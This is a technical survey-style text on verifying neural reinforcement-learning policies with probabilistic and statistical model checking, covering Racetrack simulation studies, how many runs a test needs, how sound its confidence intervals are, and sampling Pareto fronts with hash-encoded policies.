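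### Bounds for a limited number of steps

Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also group states, but they check only whether a policy fails within a fixed number of steps. Their tasks have continuous variables, such as the angle and speed of a pole a controller must balance, so there are infinitely many start states. Each group is a box that gives a range for every variable. The program splits a box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each part, then calculates a box that contains all the resulting next states. The probabilities come from random faults, which give each action a 20 per cent chance of happening twice.

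A step limit keeps the bounds of a coarse abstraction from going straight to 1. In the tower example, the two groups of round 1 would give an upper bound of 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, for seven moves and about 0.88 for 20 moves. The 2020 study stopped at seven steps for its two balancing tasks, which took 30 to 50 minutes and required up to about 225,000 groups on a computer with 64 GB of memory.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to networks that choose their actions at random. The probability of an action can differ between states in a group, so each transition has a range of probabilities, and the program assumes the worst values in that range. The horizons were 6 to 20 steps, usually the longest that the program could check in three hours.

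The shape of the groups strongly affected the results. In one task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular groups, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.63 after 30 minutes. With octagons, which also have diagonal edges, it was 0 after 33 minutes. For a car that must not hit the one in front within seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape and size of the groups and on whether the program merged overlapping ones. The tightest bound took two and a half hours to compute, and the loosest took half an hour. Bacci and Parker compute only upper bounds, so a user who stopped at 0.62 couldn't tell whether the car was dangerous or the groups were too coarse.

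## Racetrack: testing a neural policy by simulation

Simulation requires only the possible next steps from the current state, so a neural network can choose the actions without becoming part of the model. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues tested networks this way on a driving task whose largest version has almost 150 million states. They had presented the method in a 2020 conference paper, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*.

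### The car and the network

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game in which a car has to reach the goal line of a track drawn on squared paper without hitting a wall. A state consists of the car's position, its velocity and two bits that record whether it has crashed and whether it has reached the goal. In each step, the policy picks one of nine accelerations, which change each of the two velocity components by −1, 0 or 1, and the car moves by its new velocity. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the acceleration fails and the car keeps its old velocity.

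Suppose the car is at (10, 5) with velocity (2, 0) and the policy chooses the acceleration (0, 1). With probability 0.8 the velocity becomes (2, 1) and the car lands on (12, 6). With probability 0.2 the velocity stays at (2, 0) and the car lands on (12, 5). The car crashes if there is a wall in its path. A car moving five cells per step travels another ten cells before it stops, even if every attempt to brake succeeds, so the mistake that causes a crash can come several steps earlier.

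The network receives 15 numbers: the position, the velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions and three measures of the distance to the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and nine outputs, one per acceleration. Gros and colleagues trained it with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash. Networks trained with higher penalties learned to stand still or drive in circles, while those trained with lower ones learned to crash quickly. Because the reward was chosen to make training work, a separate test was needed to measure how often the car reaches the goal.

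For this test, Gros and colleagues extended modes, the simulator of the Modest Toolset. At each step, modes passes the current state to the network, receives an action, draws the noise at random and moves the car. It treats the network as a black box. Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. If the network picks an action that the model doesn't allow in the current state, modes moves to an extra "stalled" state, and the run counts as not reaching the goal.

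### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of a crash and p̂ the share of crashes in n independent runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, p̂ is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to values that are too low. An error of ε or more in either direction therefore has a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this below a chosen δ, the number of runs must satisfy

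n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Gros and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002 = 18,444.4, or 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in it, because each run contributes a single yes or no however large the model is. Extra confidence is cheap, while extra precision is expensive:

| Permitted error | Confidence | Runs |
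|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9999% | 72,544 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 73,778 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

As in any simulation, memory use doesn't grow with the size of the model or the number of runs. The network's 5,769 weights and biases, at eight bytes each, add only about 46 kilobytes.

The time, however, grows with the length of the runs, since every step requires a call to the network. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) describes a file of 18,270 Racetrack runs averaging 44 steps. That makes about 800,000 calls, which would take between 13 and 54 minutes on a single processor core. The runs are independent, so many cores can share the work.

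Most of these calls are repeats, because the simulator doesn't store the network's choices in states already visited. Building the induced chain requires only one call per state. For the platelet network, that meant at most 5,209 calls, while 18,445 simulated runs of 100 days each would take up to 1.8 million. The simulation would also be less accurate, since an error of 0.01 is large relative to a risk of 0.029. With a language model that needs 15 minutes per decision, 800,000 calls would take about 23 years.

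### What the heat maps showed

Gros and colleagues placed the car at rest on every free cell of a track and coloured each cell by the estimated probability of crashing or reaching the goal from there. On the smallest of three tracks, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On a ring-shaped track, it was above 0.25 over large areas. For the third track, which measures 30 × 33 cells, the journal article reports crash probabilities above 0.5 on significant parts, but Klauck's dissertation reports values mostly below 0.1. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the car often neither crashes nor reaches the goal on this track, so the crash probability can be much lower than the probability of missing the goal.

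Up to one interval in 20 is expected to miss the true value, so a single odd cell is little evidence of a weakness, but a whole region of bad cells is strong evidence.

Gros and colleagues then raised the noise on the 30 × 33 track from 20 to 50 per cent without retraining the network. The car reached the goal much less often, either because the network chose poor actions or because the noise made failure more likely under any policy. To find out, they removed the network from the model and used mcsta to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy. Even the best policy sometimes failed, but the network came close to that probability only near the goal line. On a track too large for mcsta, they could not have told how many of the failures were avoidable.

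The maps also showed problems that were not visible in the average reward, the usual measure of training progress. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward rose slightly, and so did the goal probability on most of the track, but in an area near the start the goal probability fell below 0.25. An engineer who looked only at the reward would have picked the later network. On the ring, a network trained only from the start line happened to find its first route along the bottom and never learned to drive through the top half. Starting the training runs from random cells solved this.

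Klauck describes a further check with TraceVis, a program that displays simulated runs in three dimensions. It showed cars that started at speed towards a wall but didn't crash. The cause was a wrong initial value in a modified version of the model. More runs would never have exposed this error, because a confidence interval accounts only for random variation from sampling.

### Larger tracks

To see how the effort grows, Gros and colleagues divided every cell of the 30 × 33 track into N² smaller ones. At N = 5 the track has 150 × 165 cells, and the model has almost 150 million states. They trained five good networks for each size. According to Klauck, this study used only 10 per cent noise to make the large tracks easier.

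The average time per start cell grew linearly with the size of the track, mainly because the runs became longer. The number of runs per cell hardly changed, staying between roughly 1,000 and 5,000. Even for the slowest network at N = 5, a start cell took only two to three minutes on average. Testing all cells took up to about 500 hours per network, and the whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years.

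The networks needed far fewer than 18,445 runs, probably because modes used an adaptive method at the time. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists it as the default in earlier versions. This method can stop early when nearly all runs end the same way, which also explains why half-trained networks took longest to test. Their runs can end either way depending on the noise, whereas networks early in training almost always crash and well-trained ones almost always reach the goal.

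The study shows that simulation can handle an MDP with 150 million states, but it doesn't show that exact checking of the same networks would have failed. With two possible outcomes per step, the Markov chain under one network may be much smaller than the full MDP.

### Uses since then

The project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a training method that pauses at regular intervals, tests the network by simulation and then trains more in the regions where it did badly. Klauck helped to develop MoGym, which trains a network on the same formal model that modes later uses for the test. This avoids a problem with COOL-MC, where the training environment and the model can differ without anyone noticing. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists a formal, executable model as a requirement of the original method. Newer software does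 not need one and runs the statistical analysis directly on ordinary training environments.

Engineers also test complete robot programs by simulation. *AS2FM* (2025) presents a tool that translates a robot's control software into a formal model, which the simulator SMC Storm tests with the same error of 0.01 and confidence of 95 per cent. In a case study with 14 interacting components, one of which was supposed to recover from a dropped block, the robot met its requirement with a probability of only 0.499. The engineers could then search the recorded runs for what had gone wrong.

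### Failures too rare to observe

The probability that a policy with failure probability p completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So after n runs without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 18,445 failure-free runs, this limit is about 1 in 6,000. Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million failure-free runs, and confirming a risk as low as the platelet model's optimum of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 10 billion.

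At 44 steps per run and a millisecond per call, 3 million runs take about 37 hours on one core, which is practical. Testing for a limit of one failure in a billion runs would take about four years. A good policy can also fail the test by chance. A policy with a true risk of one in ten million, a tenth of the limit tested with 3 million runs, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in those runs.

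Rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs considerably. Importance splitting divides the path to a failure into levels, for example by how close the car is to an unavoidable crash. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the failure probability as the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If there are six steps, each with probability 0.1, the program first simulates 1,000 runs. About 100 of them reach the first level, and the program saves the states in which they do so and starts 1,000 new runs from those states. It repeats this for each level. After 6,000 short runs, it multiplies the six fractions of runs that reached the next level and gets an estimate near one in a million. If all states on a level are equally dangerous, the estimate is typically off by about a quarter, and plain simulation would need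 some 18 million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting depends on well-chosen levels, and *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that earlier automatic ways of choosing them are ineffective when a failure depends on unlikely timing. A learned policy makes the choice harder because the danger may lie in a strange decision by the network, which the distance to the wall doesn't reveal. Importance sampling instead makes failures more frequent in the model, for example by raising the noise, and weights each run to correct for this.

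### Runs that never end

Simulating 50 steps shows whether the car crashes within 50 steps. But a run of any length may fail to show whether the car *ever* crashes, because a car that drives in circles could still crash later. Gros and colleagues stopped every run after 10,000 steps. If a circling car has a crash probability of 1 in 100,000 per step, its probability of crashing within the first 10,000 steps is only about 0.095, but it is certain to crash eventually if it keeps circling.

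The effect of a step limit depends on the property. Counting unfinished runs as failures is cautious when estimating the probability of reaching the goal, since the estimate can then only be too low. Klauck describes an option in modes that does this, and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule with a limit of 600 steps. When estimating the probability of a crash, counting unfinished runs as safe makes the policy look safer than it is. A report on such a test should therefore give the step limit and the share of runs that reached it.

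Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, found a way to end such runs properly. Their program checks whether the run has entered a set of states it can no longer leave, and requires only the model's smallest transition probability to do so. If that is 0.2 and a run has passed through a state 21 times without taking a certain exit, the exit probably doesn't exist, since the run would have missed it with a probability of at most 0.8²¹, or less than 1 per cent. However, the program has to store the states it has visited, and Budde and colleagues point out that these can include every state in the model, so its memory use isn't constant. Most benchmark models don't need this method, because their runs end in a single final state that is easy to recognise.

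### Confidence intervals that miss too often

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of repetitions, whatever that value is. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it guarantees this, and found that many tools use methods that don't. The textbook formula for a probability, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), assumes that p̂ roughly follows a bell curve, which can be badly wrong for rare events. If none of the runs fails, the interval contains only 0. With a true failure probability of 0.01, this happens in 37 per cent of tests with 100 runs, so the interval contains the true value at most 63 per cent of the time.

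Of the ten tools that let users choose the permitted error for a probability, only two used a provably sound method by default. Neither PRISM's simulator nor the earlier version of modes was among them. The adaptive method in modes gave correct results in tests, but nobody had proved that it always does, so the Racetrack intervals probably lack that guarantee too.

Budde and colleagues measured the consequences for expected rewards on 44 benchmark instances. They repeated each test 5,000 times and counted how often the 95 per cent interval contained the true value. For the methods with a fixed number of runs, each test had 1,000:

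| Method | Instances significantly below 95% | Lowest share of correct intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t-distribution | 9 | 90.2% |
| Stopping once the interval is narrow enough | 16 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding, fixed number of runs | 0 | 100% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0 | 99.9% |

With a fixed number of runs, the usual interval formulas were wrong at most about twice as often as their stated error rate. This is tolerable for a rough comparison of two networks, but not for a safety certificate. Stopping as soon as the interval looked narrow enough raised the error rate far more.

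For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures in n runs. It is always sound and needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires. The difference is much larger for rare failures. With the 3/n rule, which is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures, 3 million runs without a failure are enough to show a risk below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 trillion.

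Expected rewards are harder to estimate because a very rare run can greatly change the average. Suppose a run earns 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, so the true average is 1. In 61 per cent of tests with 500 runs, the large reward never occurs, and the textbook interval again goes from 0 to 0. On an example of this kind, Budde and colleagues found that the 95 per cent interval contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time.

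Their remedy is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error for the whole distribution of rewards at once. With 1,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the measured share of runs below any given reward differs from the true share by at most 4.3 percentage points. For a lower bound on the average, the program sets the highest 4.3 per cent of the measured rewards to zero. For an upper bound, it replaces the lowest 4.3 per cent with the largest reward possible, which can be calculated from the step limit and the highest reward per step if runs have such a limit. On the 44 benchmark instances, the resulting intervals were on average 1.7 times narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality. Without a step limit, there is usually no largest reward, so modes now reports only a lower bound. The gap between this bound and the true average shrank by a factor of about 2.6 each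 time the number of runs increased tenfold.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) used the same inequality to estimate quantiles. It tested this on a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, more than any model the exact tools handled in the earlier cases. Over 1,000 runs, a collector needed 12.9 draws on average. The interval for the true average started at 11.82 and had no upper limit, because a few extremely long runs could always raise that average. The 0.3-quantile, the number of draws that is enough in 30 per cent of runs, was between 10 and 11.

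## Policies stored as single numbers: sampling a Pareto front in constant memory

Simulating a network tests one policy, but finding a Pareto front means comparing many, and each can take up a lot of memory. For the Racetrack model, which has almost 150 million states, a table with one action per state needs about 150 megabytes at one byte per entry, so 10,000 tables need 1.5 terabytes. Lightweight strategy sampling replaces each table with a single integer. In November 2025, D'Argenio and colleagues used it to build the first statistical model checking method for Pareto fronts. Their method searches random policies and doesn't verify a trained network, though an engineer can simulate a network separately and compare the result with the front.

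### How a number becomes a policy

The technique comes from Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. When a run reaches a state s with k available actions, the simulator joins the policy's number σ and the bits of the state, hashes the result and takes the remainder after division by k:

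action = H(σ.s) mod k.

In the example of the robot that can take the yard or the street, the depot is state 0 and the crossing is state 1. At the depot, action 0 is *yard* and action 1 is *street*. At the crossing, action 0 is *go* and action 1 is *back*. A toy hash function squares the joined number and takes the remainder after division by 97. For policy 1 at the depot, the joined number is 10, its square is 100 and the hash is 3. Since 3 mod 2 = 1, the robot takes the street.

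| Policy number | Hash at depot | Action | Hash at crossing | Action | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | street | 24 | go | 0.833 |
| 2 | 12 | yard | 53 | back | 0.8 |
| 3 | 27 | street | 88 | go | 0.833 |
| 4 | 48 | yard | 32 | go | 0.8 |
| 5 | 75 | street | 79 | back | 0 |

These five numbers cover all four memoryless deterministic policies, and policy 3 repeats policy 1. The simulator calculates an action when a run needs one instead of storing a table, and it gets the same action whenever any run under that policy reaches that state.

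Legay and colleagues explain why it wouldn't work to simply make the choices with a random number generator restarted from the same seed for every run. The third choice of every run would use the same random number whatever state the robot had reached, so the policy couldn't respond to it.

The policy's decisions can depend only on what the simulator feeds into the hash function. If the simulator hashes the whole run so far, the policy has memory. This still takes constant space, because Legay and colleagues designed a hash function that computes each new value from only the previous value and the current state. If the simulator leaves some variables out, the decisions can't depend on them, which suits a device that can't observe the rest of its network.

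A policy number typically has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion policies. A model with 100 two-way choices has about 10³⁰ policies, so nearly all of them have no number. D'Argenio and colleagues treat this as a practical limitation that longer numbers could ease. Their proofs assume ideal sampling, in which the program eventually draws every memoryless deterministic policy.

### Searching for one goal

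Legay and colleagues first used the technique to find the highest and lowest probability of a single event. In a wireless network model, they drew 4,000 policies for each time limit and gave every policy the same number of runs. This wastes most of the runs on policies that are clearly not the best.

D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, allocate the runs more efficiently. With a budget of 100,000 runs per round, their program first gives 317 random policies 317 runs each. Suppose the best of them succeeds in a fifth of its runs. The program then draws 20,000 new policies, gives each five runs, enough for a policy that good to succeed once on average, and keeps those with at least one success. It divides another 100,000 runs among the remaining policies, drops the worse half, and repeats this until the estimates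 for those left are accurate enough. On the wireless network, this took 1.2 million runs per time limit instead of about 270 million.

The same program estimated the lowest probability that six tourists meet within a given number of steps, in a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states. Its estimates for two step limits were 0.496 and 0.745, compared with true values of 0.5 and 0.75, inferred from smaller versions of the model. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) extended the technique from probabilities to rewards. Analysing a trade-off between reliability and energy requires both.

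### Boxes around policies

One simulation run can measure several objectives, such as whether the robot delivered and how much energy it used. For each policy, D'Argenio and colleagues calculate the average and a confidence interval for every objective. With two objectives, the intervals form a box around the measured point.

The robot can stay, drive the direct route or take the detour. Suppose the program happens to draw only policies that stay or drive the direct route. The intervals extend 0.01 on either side of the measured average for success and 0.1 for energy. For simplicity, assume the measured averages equal the true ones.

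| Policy | Success, energy | Pessimistic corner | Optimistic corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.01, 0 |
| direct | 0.90, 2 | 0.89, 2.1 | 0.91, 1.9 |

If a box contains the policy's true values, the policy does at least as well as the pessimistic corner on both goals, so that corner is achievable. The robot can also achieve every point on the line between two such corners by choosing between their policies with a biased coin. The pessimistic corners therefore give an underapproximation, as long as all the boxes are correct. Two policy numbers and the bias of the coin specify how to achieve each point.

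The optimistic corners are not an upper limit on what a policy can achieve. In this example, the highest success probability at either corner is 0.91, but the detour succeeds with probability 0.99. More runs would shrink the two boxes but would not reveal the detour, because the program never drew a policy that takes it.

Correcting for this requires the probability that sampling has missed a better policy. For the small robot, each random number selects the detour with probability 1/3, so ten draws all miss it with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. In a large model, nobody knows the share of good policies, and D'Argenio and colleagues point out that finding it is essentially the same as solving the original problem. They conclude that no method that treats the model as a black box can guarantee an upper bound in finite time. The exact search with weight vectors avoids this problem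 because each solve maximises over all policies.

### Two thousand intervals at once

With 1,000 policies and two objectives, there are 2,000 intervals, so at 90 per cent confidence about 200 could miss the true value. A single box that is too optimistic can push the front beyond what any policy achieves. The front is especially sensitive to such errors because it consists of the policies that had the best estimates. Legay and colleagues note that without a correction, the highest estimated probability tends towards 1 as the number of policies grows, whatever the true values are.

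D'Argenio and colleagues use the union bound, also known as the Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one of several errors happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a total error of 0.1, each of the 2,000 intervals may therefore have an error of 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.00005. By Hoeffding's bound, an accuracy of 0.01 then takes

ln(2 / 0.00005) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 53,000 runs per policy,

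compared with about 15,000 for a single interval with an error of 0.1. The number of runs per policy rises only by a factor of 3.5, because the error probability is inside a logarithm. Doubling the number of policies adds about 3,500 runs to each. The total is still large, at 53 million runs for 1,000 policies, although both objectives share the same runs.

For probabilities, the Clopper–Pearson interval would reduce the 53,000 runs to about 41,000. Šidák's correction, which uses the independence of different policies, would save only about 260 runs per policy. It can't replace the union bound between two objectives of the same policy, since their values come from the same runs and may depend on each other.

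For a total such as energy, the accuracy depends on the largest possible value. If a run uses between 0 and 10 units, 53,000 runs give an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01. If a run can last 10,000 steps and use one unit per step, the error grows to 100 units, which is too large to usefully estimate an average of 2 or 5.

Costs with no known maximum are even harder to handle, because the pessimistic corner requires an upper bound on the average cost. Budde and colleagues prove that such a bound is possible in theory if the program is given limits on the number of states, the rewards and the smallest transition probability. But for one chain with five states, their formula requires a step limit of more than 500 million. A guaranteed front with such a cost therefore requires a limit on the cost itself.

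### Sampling until someone stops it

The union bound requires the number of intervals in advance, which is a problem if the program should keep drawing policies until the user stops it. D'Argenio and colleagues solve this by drawing policies in batches and giving each batch a fixed fraction f of the remaining error. With a total error of 0.1 and f = 0.5, the first batch gets 0.05, the second 0.025, the third 0.0125 and so on. The sum never exceeds 0.1, however many batches follow. The program divides each batch's share equally among its policies.

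Later batches have a smaller permitted probability of error, so their policies need more runs for the same accuracy. The table shows the runs per policy required by Hoeffding's bound for batches of 100 policies, with two objectives and an accuracy of 0.01.

| Batch | Error left for the batch, f = 0.5 | Runs per policy | Error left for the batch, f = 0.1 | Runs per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 44,900 | 0.01 | 53,000 |
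| 2 | 0.025 | 48,400 | 0.009 | 53,500 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 58,800 | 0.0066 | 55,100 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 76,100 | 0.0039 | 57,700 |

The larger fraction needs fewer runs at first, but by the seventh batch the smaller one has used fewer in total. D'Argenio and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculations with the Clopper–Pearson interval, and also found that f matters little when the batches are large. They keep the accuracy fixed and let the number of runs grow. With a fixed number of runs, the boxes of later policies would keep growing.

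This scheme has two guarantees. Whenever the user stops it, the pessimistic corners form a correct underapproximation with 90 per cent confidence. If it runs forever with ideal sampling, it will eventually have drawn every policy that is a corner of the true front, and from then on the optimistic corners form a correct overapproximation with the same confidence. For d objectives and an accuracy of ε, both bounds end up within 2ε√d of the true front, which is about 0.028 for two objectives and an accuracy of 0.01. The user can't tell when the scheme has drawn all these policies, so the second guarantee doesn't help anyone who has to stop after a finite time.

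### Three ways to spend a fixed budget

The incremental scheme gives every policy in a batch the same number of runs, even those that perform badly. D'Argenio and colleagues also developed three algorithms that start with a fixed number of runs and give fewer of them to policies that look bad. Each algorithm selects promising policies in a search phase and measures them in an evaluation phase. The implementation gives both phases the same number of runs. The examples below use 1,000 initial policies and ten rounds of 100,000 runs.

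The fixed iteration budget algorithm, FIB, adapts smart sampling to several objectives. It draws all 1,000 policies at the start and runs each one 100 times. If 50 remain after the first round, each gets 2,000 of the next 100,000 runs. FIB therefore measures a shrinking set of policies with increasing accuracy, but never adds new ones.

The fixed strategy budget algorithm, FSB, uses the freed runs to draw more policies, which helps when good policies are rare. After the same first round, the 50 survivors get only 100 further runs each. The remaining 95,000 runs go to 475 new policies, which get 200 runs each to match the survivors' total. If nearly all policies fail in every round, FSB samples about 2,900 policies in ten rounds, compared with 1,000 for FIB.

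Weight vector refinement (WVR) is closer to the exact method. It chooses the weights that point to where the optimistic and pessimistic fronts are furthest apart, then scores every policy by the weighted sum of its objectives. The better half gets more runs, then the better half of those, and so on. A policy that scores badly drops out only until the next weight vector, since it may be good for other weights. Unlike in the exact method, a weight vector only determines which of the policies already drawn get more runs. FIB and FSB don't use weights, since a simulator measures all objectives in every run.

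### When to discard a policy

The simplest rule discards a policy if some other policy, the witness, has averages at least as good on every objective. This can give the wrong result when the averages are inaccurate. With 100 runs, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time is typically off by about 0.05.

Five stricter rules require a minimum gap between the averages, based on the widths of the intervals. Suppose policy A has a measured success rate of 0.80 ± 0.03 and policy B has one of 0.84 ± 0.05, so the gap is 0.04. The rules give these results for success. A rule discards A only if B also passes the same test on every other objective.

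| Rule | Required gap | In the example | Discard A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | 0 | yes |
| Far enough | the smaller of the two errors | 0.03 | yes |
| Far from excluded | the error of A | 0.03 | yes |
| Far from witness | the error of B | 0.05 | no |
| Far from each other | the larger of the two errors | 0.05 | no |
| Conservatively far | the sum of both errors | 0.08 | no |

A strict rule keeps many mediocre policies and uses runs on them, while a loose rule occasionally discards a good policy after an unlucky start. Losing a good policy can make the final front worse than necessary, but the guarantee still holds because it covers only the policies that the program evaluates at the end.

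That guarantee depends on the evaluation phase using new runs. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed with probability 0.5, and the program runs each one 100 times. The policy with the most successes will typically show a success rate of about 0.66. If the program picked this policy and calculated an ordinary confidence interval from the same 100 runs, the interval would probably exclude the true rate of 0.5. New runs are independent of the choice, so they give an unbiased estimate.

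Using fresh runs also limits the correction for multiple comparisons to the surviving policies. If 20 policies with two objectives share a million runs, each gets 50,000, and by Hoeffding's bound the estimates are accurate to within about 0.008. If all 1,000 policies survive, each gets only 1,000 runs, and the estimates are accurate to within about 0.07. The algorithms therefore work less well on models in which many policies are about equally good, since even the simple rule may leave many of them to evaluate.

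### Good policies that are too rare to draw

Random sampling works poorly when a good result requires many correct decisions in a row. If 20 two-way choices must all be right, a random policy has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of getting them right, and 10,000 draws have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a policy.

| Two-way choices that must be right | Policies that qualify | Chance of finding one in 10,000 draws |
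|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.99% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 26% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1% |
| 30 | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | 0.001% |

When each state has more actions, fewer decisions are needed to make a suitable policy rare. Racetrack has nine accelerations, so if only one is right in each of seven states, a suitable policy comes up on average once in 4,782,969 draws.

This calculation depends on the share of policies that come close to the optimum, not on the number of states or the total number of policies. This explains why sampling worked on the tourist model with its 5 × 10¹⁶ states. It also worked on most of the standard case studies in the 2014 work on smart sampling, but not on a self-stabilising algorithm, for which the estimates missed the true values by more than the permitted error. In that work, D'Argenio and colleagues defended sampling by arguing that exact methods are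 even easier to defeat. Three independent counters from 0 to 1,000 make about a billion states, which was typically enough to defeat exact methods at the time.

Hashing also prevents the program from improving a good policy step by step. Even if policy 4,712 is excellent, policy 4,713 is no more likely to be good than any other, because a hash function is designed to turn a small change in input into a completely different output. Reinforcement learning can build on what has worked, but it usually has to store what it learns. In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) used both approaches to plan transport in an open-pit mine, where exact checking was infeasible even for small mines. For learning, they used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in the states it has visited, so its memory use can grow with the model.

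### Setting a trained network beside the sampled front

A trained network has no policy number, but modes can simulate it on the same model and measure the same objectives. The result is another box that can go in the same diagram as the front. *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* (Hartmanns and Klauck, 2022) had already compared sampled policies, deep learning and exact checking on Racetrack.

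For a fair comparison, the engineer has to reserve a separate share of the total error for the network's intervals before looking at the results. The step limit and the treatment of unfinished runs must also be the same for the network as for the sampled policies. If the engineer picked the network from several candidates by simulation, its box must come from fresh runs, for the same reason as the boxes of the sampled policies.

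Suppose sampling guarantees a success probability of 0.89 with an energy use of 2.1, and the network's intervals are 0.85 ± 0.01 and 3 ± 0.1. Even the best values in the network's intervals, 0.86 and 2.9, are worse on both goals. With the stated confidence, a better policy exists, and the engineer has the number that encodes it. However, if the better point lies between two corners of the Pareto front, achieving it may require choosing randomly between policies, and the comparison then doesn't show that a better deterministic policy exists.

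If the network's box overlaps the front, the comparison is inconclusive, but more runs may settle it. If even the box's pessimistic corner lies beyond the front, the network achieves a trade-off that neither the sampled policies nor their mixtures are guaranteed to reach. The engineer can then add that corner to the underapproximation to improve the front, provided the shared error covers all the boxes.

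This still doesn't show that the network is close to the best possible policy. If the task needs 20 correct decisions, a mediocre network can beat all 10,000 random policies. Finding an upper bound on what any policy could achieve requires another method, such as a calculation on the full model if it fits into memory.

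## Forty benchmark instances: where exact tools stopped and how close sampling came

To see how much sampling misses, D'Argenio and colleagues tested their algorithms on models whose true front they could mostly find by other means. They used 15 models, most of them in several sizes, for a total of 40 instances ranging from 77 states to 2.7 billion.

Four of the models come from QComp 2023, a comparison of verification tools. The other eleven are variants of four tasks that researchers commonly use in reinforcement learning:

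- Deep sea treasure: a submarine searches for treasure. Larger treasures lie deeper and cost more fuel to reach. In a second version, the submarine may implode if it dives too quickly.
- Fruit tree: the policy picks a branch at every fork, and each leaf of the tree carries a fruit with different amounts of two or six nutrients.
- Breakable bottles: a person carries bottles from one place to another until exhausted. Anyone holding more than one bottle has a 10 per cent chance of breaking one with each movement. The objectives are the bottles broken, the bottles delivered and the steps taken.
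- Puddle world: a version of Racetrack in which the car may leave the track. Driving through the puddles beside it is shorter but earns a penalty.

D'Argenio and colleagues chose these benchmarks before running any experiments, so they didn't pick them to suit the method. They computed the exact fronts with Storm's exact-fraction mode where possible and with mcsta otherwise. The time limit per instance was one hour for the exact tools and ten minutes for sampling, on a computer with 128 GB of memory.

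Each instance was tested under 54 settings, which combined the three fixed-budget algorithms with six rules for discarding policies and three ways of dividing the budget. Every setting had about a million simulation runs to search for good policies and another million to evaluate them. Each setting was repeated with three random seeds, for a total of 6,480 searches.

### Two measures of distance

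The main measure is the multiplicative epsilon, called the quality factor here. It is the smallest factor by which every point of the sampled front has to improve for the front to cover the whole true front. Improving means multiplying the objectives to be maximised and dividing those to be minimised. A factor of 1 means the sampled front already covers the true front.

The made-up delivery robot's front has corners at (0, 0) for staying, (0.90, 2) for the direct route and (0.99, 5) for the detour. If sampling finds the first two but misses the detour, the sampled front stops at a success probability of 0.90, while the true front reaches 0.99. Ignoring the measurement error, the quality factor is therefore 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

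Now suppose sampling finds the two routes but never draws a policy that stays at the depot. The lowest energy on the sampled front is then 2, while the true minimum is 0. The quality factor is infinite because dividing 2 by a finite number cannot give 0. It would still be infinite if the sampled minimum were 0.001, even though an error that small wouldn't matter to an engineer.

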